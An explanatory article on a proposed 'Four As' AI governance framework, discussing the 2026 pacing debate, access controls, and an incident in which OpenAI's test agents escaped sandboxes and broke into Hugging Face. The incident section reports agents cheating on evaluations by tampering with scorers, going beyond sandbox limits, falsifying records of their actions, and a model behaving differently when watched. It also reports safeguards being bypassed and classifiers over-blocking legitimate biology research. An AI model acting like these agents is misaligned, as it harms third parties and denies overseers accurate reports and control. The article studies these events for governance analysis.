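# The "Four As" framework for AI governance: Action, Access, Authority and Allocation

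## What the two researchers proposed and the debate they were answering

The Four As is a framework for sorting questions about how societies should govern artificial intelligence. Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, computer scientists at Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge, England, set it out in an article in the journal *AI and Ethics* that reached the press in November 2026. They divide the subject into four problems (Action, Access, Authority and Allocation) and make a different party responsible for each, based on who can enforce a remedy. The article responds to a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. They think that argument conflates several separate questions.

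"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. The same general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and look for security holes in somebody else's software, so its makers cannot list all its uses in advance. Developers also run these models as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little human involvement. In late 2026, frontier companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

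AI governance is the set of laws, company rules, contracts and oversight arrangements through which people decide what developers may build, who may use it and for what. Companies still make many of these decisions. Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* points out that developers decide how to assess their own technology, which risks to accept and when to release a product. Governments have begun to seek a more direct role. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order that set up a framework for government assessment of advanced models.

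*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, traces a chain from the model to the computing power behind it, then to the application and the place of use, often across several countries. No single organisation controls the whole chain. The workable arrangement is what governance theorists call "polycentric", in which several partly independent centres each have their own means of control and watch one another. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system cannot retrain the underlying model, but it can insist that a doctor make the final decision. The developer can retrain the model but cannot impose that requirement on the hospital. Answering a governance question therefore includes specifying who should act.

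### The four problems and their enforcers

Prakash and van der Linde give each problem to an enforcer, meaning the party that can make a fix stick.

- Action is the problem of whether humans keep effective control over what an AI system does, and its enforcers are the developers.
- Access is the problem of who may obtain or use an AI capability that could cause serious harm, and its enforcers are regulators.
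- Authority is the problem of which judgements people may hand to an AI system, and its enforcers are the institutions that deploy the system.
- Allocation is the problem of how the benefits, burdens and power that come from AI are distributed, and its enforcers are governments.

The two researchers defend the division by asking whether fully solving one problem would make the others disappear, which they call an independence test.

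A single press account, The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges*, is the source for these details, the independence test, the authors' remarks on politicians and company heads, and the limits they place on their own work. The definitions are the outlet's paraphrase, and the authors' own wording may be narrower or more qualified.

Assigning enforcers is the more distinctive half of the proposal. Many lists of ethical principles for AI already exist. A widely cited survey of these guidelines, which The Brighter Side of News recommends as background reading, found that they broadly agree on principles but differ widely on how to apply them. Naming an enforcer is one way to address that disagreement, because it makes a particular party responsible for upholding a principle such as "humans must stay in control".

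The mapping is coarse, though. A regulator is normally part of a government, so the enforcers of Access and Allocation can only be told apart by the powers they use. Access would involve licensing and export control, and Allocation would presumably involve taxation, competition law and public spending. Developers, as the enforcers of Action, would be policing their own products while competing to sell them. Whether they can do that unaided was one of the main points in the dispute that the two researchers wanted to reframe.

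### The dispute over speed

Prakash calls the choice between accelerating AI development and slowing it down "too blunt". That choice had dominated discussion of frontier AI since the summer of 2026, usually under the name "pacing", which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safeguards can keep up.

Pacing means slowing the race to build stronger models, not switching off existing products. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would go on using today's chatbots, businesses would keep finding new uses for them, and researchers would keep studying them.

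Employees of AI companies introduced the slogan "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 as the title of a statement asking for an international effort with American backing. They did not ask for a halt to AI development. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Pacing the Frontier* describes the question they raised as whether governance, oversight and public understanding can keep up with the technology, not whether AI should continue to advance. That same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned in an essay that capabilities were growing faster than researchers' understanding of them.

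Two resignations at Anthropic then intensified the debate. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Jon Benton left complaining that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, a scientist at the company, then resigned too, warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that the industry should slow improvements in capability whenever safeguards cannot keep pace, and should spend the time gained on security, testing, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), his reasons included the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a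 platform for sharing AI models, the prospect of swarms of misaligned agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Sharma adds a forecast that within six to twelve months, without sufficient safeguards, AI could direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet.

Amodei saw little merit in similar proposals in 2023 but has since changed position. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, manipulation or cyberattacks, so a pause would have given researchers time but little to study. Current systems provide far more evidence of what they can do and how they fail, so in Amodei's view a month of delay would improve safety more now than it would have then. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could cut the risk substantially, provided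 developers use the time to improve alignment.

Fladgate summarises the essay's three-part plan. Outside evaluators would have permanent access to AI companies to verify their safety measures. The frontier laboratories would coordinate on common safety standards, for which Amodei sought a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Democratic and authoritarian governments would also coordinate with each other.

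Amodei's rivals quickly expressed support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would adopt the proposal to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis said that the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and tied it to his own plan for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models. The three men agree on the diagnosis, and Sharma, who collected their responses, presents them as a convergence, but they differ on who should check the models. All three proposals concern inspection, so a company could accept any of them without slowing down.

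Others in the United States doubted the plan for largely unrelated reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. As Fladgate explains it, Ferguson worries that coordination among the few companies already at the frontier could entrench them there.

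Some evidence supports Zuckerberg's argument, but more counts against it. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and at the end of September it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. But Rodriguez also reports that when Astra was later tested, it could detect about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to be the first to slow down, even if all would prefer that everybody did. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right in its safety framework to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without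 comparable ones.

If companies cannot restrain themselves, the obvious next resort is government, but the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, both objected. President Donald Trump rejected a substantial slowdown because the United States must stay ahead of China, according to The Brighter Side of News's account of the article's summary of events. In September Trump also dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" before the United Nations General Assembly. China objected to proposals that it saw as constraints on its own development. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after Amodei's essay, includes the Chinese description of the campaign as a "Cold War tactic". The two objections reinforce each other, because American leaders cite Chinese competition as the reason not to slow down, while Chinese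 officials suspect that an American proposal to slow down is an attempt to compete. Amodei's third element, coordination between rival governments, requires both countries to take part.

Some politicians wanted to go much further than pacing. More than 70 members of the British parliament, from both houses, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a legal ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, and to seek an international agreement against it. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) treats the ban as less important than AI safety becoming a matter for defence ministries and security agencies. Once that happens, policymakers become more willing to impose restrictions despite the economic cost, and companies' voluntary promises persuade them less.

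The argument has continued since the article appeared. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI development that came out of meetings convened by King Charles III. One principle is that humans must always control the technology. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that at the launch Hassabis called for "the time and space to get the science right" and for ten times more resources and talent in safety and security research.

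The four problems help explain why the participants so often talked past one another. Amodei mainly fears that people will lose control of swarms of agents, which is a problem of Action, while Ferguson mainly fears that a few companies will lock in their advantage, which is a problem of Allocation. Both can be right, and a single decision about the speed of AI development would not settle both concerns. The two researchers draw a similar lesson, so they call a global slowdown an incomplete objective rather than a wrong one.

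### What the framework does not claim

The article is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. Prakash and van der Linde built their categories from the ethics literature and from earlier attempts to govern powerful technologies, including nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. The value of such work depends on whether its distinctions are sound and whether they help people make better decisions.

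The two researchers state several limits, according to The Brighter Side of News. The four categories identify where an obligation arises but do not rank risks by severity or probability. A regulator with a fixed budget could use the framework to see that a new model raises both a control problem and an access problem, but not to learn which is more urgent. The framework also cannot establish how dangerous a particular system is, which requires testing the system.

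The two researchers do not present the Four As as a complete list of the harms that AI can cause. Others have attempted something closer to that, such as a repository of more than a thousand risks. Four categories are far easier to keep in mind but less detailed. The researchers regard the categories as separable in analysis but accept that a single system can raise all four problems at once.

The two researchers describe their sorting of recent events into the categories as qualitative, so another reader could classify the same event differently, and no measurement would settle the disagreement. There is no report of any institution adopting the approach, and nobody has measured whether it improves decisions.

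## Action: whether people can control what an AI system does

Action is the problem of human control over AI systems. As The Brighter Side of News reports the definition, it depends on whether operators can intervene, not on whether they act in good faith. A conscientious company running an authorised test still has an Action problem if its staff cannot interrupt the system when it goes wrong. A criminal with perfect control of a model poses an Access problem rather than an Action problem, because the danger is that the criminal has the model at all.

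Effective control involves at least three abilities, which the reported definition does not separate. People must be able to notice what the system is doing and understand that it is wrong, stop it, and correct the result by repairing the damage and changing the system so that it does not do the same thing again. A company can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a bank might see a trading program making repeated bad trades but have no way to halt it, or it might halt the program at once but be unable to reverse the trades.

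Prakash and van der Linde imagine an AI agent with advanced hacking skills that passes its containment tests and that its operators can reliably interrupt. They argue that a narrow safety check might treat the control problem as solved while questions of access and authority remain open. But the control problem might be open too, because they don't say whether anybody would notice that the agent needed interrupting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company even though OpenAI had a working off switch.

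### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the public internet, and disabled some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The incident is close to a pure case of Action because the staff were authorised to run the test, its purpose was to help the company design safeguards, and no outsider misused anything.

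OpenAI invited METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine how the agents behaved. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), summarised the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. An internal research model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, for roughly 5%.

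The investigators also found that agents had deliberately falsified parts of the record of their own actions in more than 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they saw were tests and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The finding still matters for control because people rely on these records to find out what an agent did.

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the planned remedies. Most of the evidence about where human control failed therefore comes from OpenAI's own technical report, which METR did not check. OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the report's key findings. The main dates from the report follow, with Hugging Face's public disclosure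 added.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training runs start finding notes that other agents have left on a shared internal server |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using this message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking evaluation and advise that they need not stop it |
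| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over the server. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
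| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and begins containment |

OpenAI failed most clearly at noticing the problem. Its staff or tools picked up signs of trouble in May, in June and again on 5 July, but the company did not understand them. OpenAI acknowledges that even after the July shutdown, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The company then missed the attack while it was happening.

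OpenAI's first public statement, in July, said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Reuters, as relayed by Paganini (2026), reported that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had alerted the FBI and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI did find the activity on its own systems, but late. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible. It learned that they were four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

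OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agents on 27 June, but its staff judged that they did not need to use them. On 5 July it showed that it could take the server offline the same day. It closed the routes it knew about and restarted two days later, but the agents had a new way of communicating within a day. Fortune (2026) describes the attempt to cut off their messages as not entirely successful. The ability to stop a system therefore requires an off switch, somebody willing to use it on incomplete evidence, and somebody to decide what must be true before the system runs again.

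The people who stopped the attack worked for its victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it detected and responded to the intrusion, largely with the help of its own AI. The definition of Action refers to control by "humans" without specifying which ones. If control by anyone counts, Hugging Face's defence makes the July attack look like a partial success for human control. That seems wrong, because a developer should not have to rely on the people its agents attack. A more useful definition would require control by those responsible for the system.

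Correction succeeded in part. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it could replace stolen credentials. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody can completely reverse a disclosure. The model may be harder to repair. While the first message board existed, OpenAI was training the agents that built the second, so they may have learned the behaviour there. If so, missing the signs in May both delayed the response and allowed the unwanted behaviour into the training of the model that later caused the harm.

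Outsiders disagreed about what the episode showed. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran cited by Tom's Hardware, called it a control failure, arguing that a model able to do these things was not fully contained. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress emphasised that researchers had given the models roughly 200 impossible tasks, and that the agents bypassed the constraints instead of failing gracefully. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier.

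All three views describe a problem of Action, so the category does not help to choose between them, but the remedy depends on which view is right. Better sandboxes would address a leaky test environment, but not a model's tendency to get around any obstacle between it and a high score. To address that tendency, OpenAI would have to change how it trains its models.

The incident also shows how much human control already depends on AI. The agents had sent about 70,000 messages and files. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators considered a manual review "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Greenblatt had no strong reason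 to expect sabotage this time, but he expects that this will probably change with future models. If he is right, people could still be able to shut a system down but have no independent way of knowing when they should.

### Developers as enforcers

Prakash and van der Linde make developers responsible for Action, and the July attack supports their view well. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody outside the company had bought or deployed it, and nobody outside could switch it off. Similar cases are likely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

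The remedies also depend on the developer, since outsiders can request changes but only OpenAI can make them. OpenAI said that it would restrict internet access, isolate its sandboxes more strictly and invest more in monitoring its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. It would also escalate incidents faster and pause some activity when staff could not quickly explain a security alert, a rule that would apply directly to the alert of 27 June.

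An article on AIhub objects to attributing an AI failure to the system's "autonomous nature", because this draws attention away from the human decisions behind every training run, permission and deployment. OpenAI's staff disabled safeguards for the test, gave many agents the same shared credentials and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Each choice may have looked reasonable at the time, but the staff could have chosen differently.

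None of this shows that developers will use their control when doing so is against their interests. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model warrants caution, then moved them as competitive pressure grew. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June may have misjudged an alert, but anyone who makes such a decision for a developer works for a company that loses time and money by stopping. OpenAI slowed some of its research after the incident, which shows that a company can accept these losses once the harm is public. To prevent harm, a company has to accept them earlier, when the evidence is weaker and nobody outside is watching.

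The word "enforcer" obscures this difficulty. Developers have the technical means to make a fix last, but enforcement ordinarily means making somebody do what they would prefer not to do, and a company cannot dependably do that to itself. It would be clearer to describe developers as the party that carries out the fix, and to ask separately who can compel them.

At present, often nobody can control what an AI system does. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It found that Britain lacked, among other things, statutory powers to access models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a system. Most of these would help an outside authority notice a problem or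 halt a dangerous system. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge a developer's controls, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

METR has proposed a more modest check. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the need extends beyond OpenAI. METR's July inquiry was a useful precedent, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts without paying for the assessment. But OpenAI invited the investigators and had to agree to the scope, so the inquiry depended on its cooperation.

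Making developers responsible for control does not work for open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them. After publication, the developer cannot see what the copies are doing, switch them off or retrain them. Responsibility for control then passes to whoever runs each copy, and regulators have as much trouble reaching all those people as the developer does. The Commons committee lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" as another gap. Developers are plausible enforcers of Action only for models they keep on their own computers, and for the decision whether to publish.

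### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement on how companies should control their most advanced models. It is titled the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

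The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
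2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangements, receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing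 method. The Indian Express' *Don’t wait for consensus on AI governance* criticises the accord for specifying no standards or enforcement mechanisms, which gives the companies considerable discretion.

Finland and Norway began a rival initiative, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 28 countries have endorsed. It goes further by proposing mandatory testing before deployment, common standards for reporting incidents, and an institution to set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China, where binding rules would matter most, have not joined, and The Indian Express considers the route to implementation unclear. The current alternative is an agreement that includes leading developers but cannot bind them.

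Prakash and van der Linde read the White House Accord as almost entirely about Action, with nothing on access, delegated authority or distribution. The text largely supports this reading. The promise about unintended hacking could describe the July incident, and the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee are all meant to check whether the company's controls work. None of these measures limits which decisions a hospital or an army may hand to a model, or addresses who profits from AI or pays for its effects.

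"Almost entirely" is a fair description of the accord's focus on Action, but "unaddressed" slightly understates what its monitoring contributes to Access. A company watches for biological and chemical capabilities partly because a person might use a model to make a weapon. That is a concern about misuse, since a model that obeyed such a person perfectly would still be under control in the sense that matters for Action. Monitoring is also a precondition for any sensible restriction, because nobody can decide who should have a dangerous capability without knowing that the model has it. But the accord does not specify who may obtain a model that turns out to be dangerous, what checks a customer must pass, or whether a company may publish the weights.

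The imbalance is also less surprising given that the researchers make developers responsible for Action and others responsible for the remaining three problems. An agreement among companies that build or supply AI ought therefore to concentrate on control. The criticism applies better to the other signatory, Trump, who signed as head of a government. In the framework, governments and their regulators enforce Allocation and Access, but his signature added no commitment on either.

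A more serious weakness within Action is that the accord contains no explicit duty to stop. It provides for monitoring and audits to detect problems, and it repeatedly requires companies to fix what they find. A company might do so by halting a training run or an evaluation, but none of the four layers requires this, even while an alert remains unexplained.

The accord might have helped at one or two points in the events of July. OpenAI already had monitoring, which raised an alert on 27 June. An internal team with real power to require a fix might have overruled the advice to let the run continue, and an outside evaluator might have asked why agents were leaving one another messages. None of the four layers would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face within a fixed time, or to show anyone that the problem was solved before restarting on 7 July.

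Prakash and van der Linde warn that procedural review can appear to provide accountability while leaving people unable to change what a system does. The accord carries this risk because a company could appoint the team, the auditor and the committee without giving any of them the power to halt a run.

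## Access: who may obtain or use a dangerous capability

An AI system can do exactly what its user asks and still raise a problem of Access, as The Brighter Side of News reports. The problem can arise because the wrong person obtains a working tool, even if nobody loses control of it.

When Anthropic launched its model Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a test that shows how the same capability can be both useful and dangerous. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use to carry treatments into cells. It beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. A company developing gene therapies would want this ability, but Anthropic warns that it could also help a malicious user design a dangerous virus. Making the model more accurate would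 not solve this problem, because it would help both users.

The reported definition of Access does not specify how much the AI must contribute to the harm. Anthropic looks for "uplift", meaning help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. By that test, whether a model raises an Access problem depends partly on what other tools can do, so the answer can change even if the model does not.

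### Weights, full service and restricted versions

Obtaining software differs from using it. A person who has a model's weights can copy them, run them in private and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Someone who uses the model through a company's service only sends requests to computers the company controls, so the company can log those requests, refuse them or close the account. It can also sell a restricted version that answers most questions normally but not the dangerous ones.

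Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through its Project Glasswing programme. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

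A classifier works only from the text of a request, and a question about a software flaw reads much the same whether a defender or an attacker wrote it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. In June this meant diverting most questions about biology and chemistry, including ordinary research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version in early testing. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks.

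The restrictions have held up fairly well. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of harmful behaviour, and found none. But the British AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

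Capabilities can also spread through ordinary use of a model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers and acquires some of its abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude, and it fears that somebody will release the resulting models without safeguards. Closing the account of a customer who distils a model does not recover what the customer has already copied.

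### Clearances, licences and export controls

Prakash and van der Linde note that other fields already manage Access with security clearances, licensing and export controls.

| Instrument | What officials check | Who decides | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A person's identity, history and trustworthiness, and their need for the information | A government agency | The agency withdraws the clearance, and a leak can lead to prosecution |
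| Licence | Competence and safeguards for a stated activity | A regulator or professional body | A fine, or suspension or loss of the licence |
| Export control | The item, its destination, its recipient and the intended use | A government department | A fine, prison or loss of the right to export |

The idea of security clearances carries over fairly well to AI because governments designed them for secrets, which are as easy to copy as software. Revoking access works better for AI models than for secrets, since a customer who loses an account can no longer use the model, while an official who loses a clearance still remembers the secrets. To protect the weights themselves, developers most need to vet their own staff, because an employee could copy the file.

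The nearest equivalent in AI is a private scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive tasks such as analysing malware. They must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. The middle tier allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, for up to 75 users. The highest tier, for up to 25 users, covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government review every application for it together.

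These checks are less thorough than those for a state clearance. For the upper tiers, an organisation has to attest that it carries out background checks, so Anthropic relies on the employer to vet the people who will use the model. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. If it sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". Loss of access is the only penalty for breaking the programme's rules, though a person who used the model for a crime could still be prosecuted under ordinary law.

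Licensing regulates activities more than people. A pharmacist's licence permits the sale of certain drugs under certain conditions, and an inspector can check the premises. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets similar terms for organisations that want to use its main models for biology. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity and affiliation, and whether the research fits the institution's mission. An approved customer may do only the kinds of work described in its application. It must name somebody to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

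A public licensing body usually has to follow published criteria, and rejected applicants can normally appeal. But OpenAI can suspend a customer on its own judgement and change the terms by posting new ones with reasonable notice. The arrangement works only while OpenAI runs the model. A licence to hold a copy of the weights would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector who found one copy could not know whether there were others.

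On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export control order that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

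Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Even a working check at login would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, a business may have built the model into its own software, where a foreign employee could use it without opening an Anthropic account.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could easily get elsewhere. One of the models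 tested was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and an order to Anthropic could not restrict access to it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The order therefore served more to extract concessions than to restrict access permanently. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington took a gentler approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

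### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Van der Linde names Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab as a case in which governance depends on who can reach a capability, not on whether the capability exists. The government announced it on 24 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and on speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit organisation, with these backers:

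- The British government is providing £100 million.
- OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, and "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access to models and technical support.
- Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models.
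- Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide access to its own AI models for biology.

The companies' share is therefore worth up to £200 million, but Stan (2026) stresses in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of it is cash. The credits pay for the companies' own products at prices the companies set. The lab cannot use them to hire a virologist or, presumably, to switch to a competitor's model.

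The announcement does not define "trusted access", although the whole arrangement depends on it. OpenAI's public documents give some idea of what it involves. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme for "vetted partners" that build defences against biological threats with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. The programme is open to qualified applicants from any country. According to *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI asks applicants about biosecurity, access controls and who will do the work. It reviews the proposals itself and says it cannot give detailed feedback to those it turns down. The lab may have negotiated better terms than an ordinary applicant, but neither side has published the terms.

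Anthropic's side of the deal also involves the US government. *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was setting up access to its Mythos-class models for biologists "in partnership with the US government". By November, organisations could apply through an expanded Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A British public project may thus depend on a scheme that American officials helped to design. If the June export order had still been in force when the lab opened, its British scientists would have counted as foreign nationals and could not have used either model.

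Such access can change quickly, as Britain has already seen. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before launch, although comparable American organisations received it. British officials feared that American laboratories were becoming protectionist, and Anthropic did not explain its decision. At first only selected American organisations could use the model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute tested the next version before its release in November.

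Each company apparently decides whether the lab gets access to its models and on what conditions. The lab will work with universities, companies and several public bodies, but it is unclear who inside the lab will decide whether a visiting researcher or a partner's employee may use a model that the public cannot. A scientific advisory committee might do this, but the Cabinet Office has yet to give details of the committee's role. Stan adds that the government named no director, site or start date, and did not say how many years the £100 million must cover. The announcement also does not specify how much notice a company must give before withdrawing a model, which could matter a great deal during an epidemic.

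### Regulators as enforcers

Prakash and van der Linde make regulators responsible for Access, but that mostly does not match who controls access in late 2026. In van der Linde's own test case, no regulator has an announced role in controlling access to the models. Britain's medicines regulator will work with the lab, but on preparing for health emergencies and regulating medicines designed by AI. The cybersecurity schemes are broadly similar, with companies writing the rules and checking the applicants.

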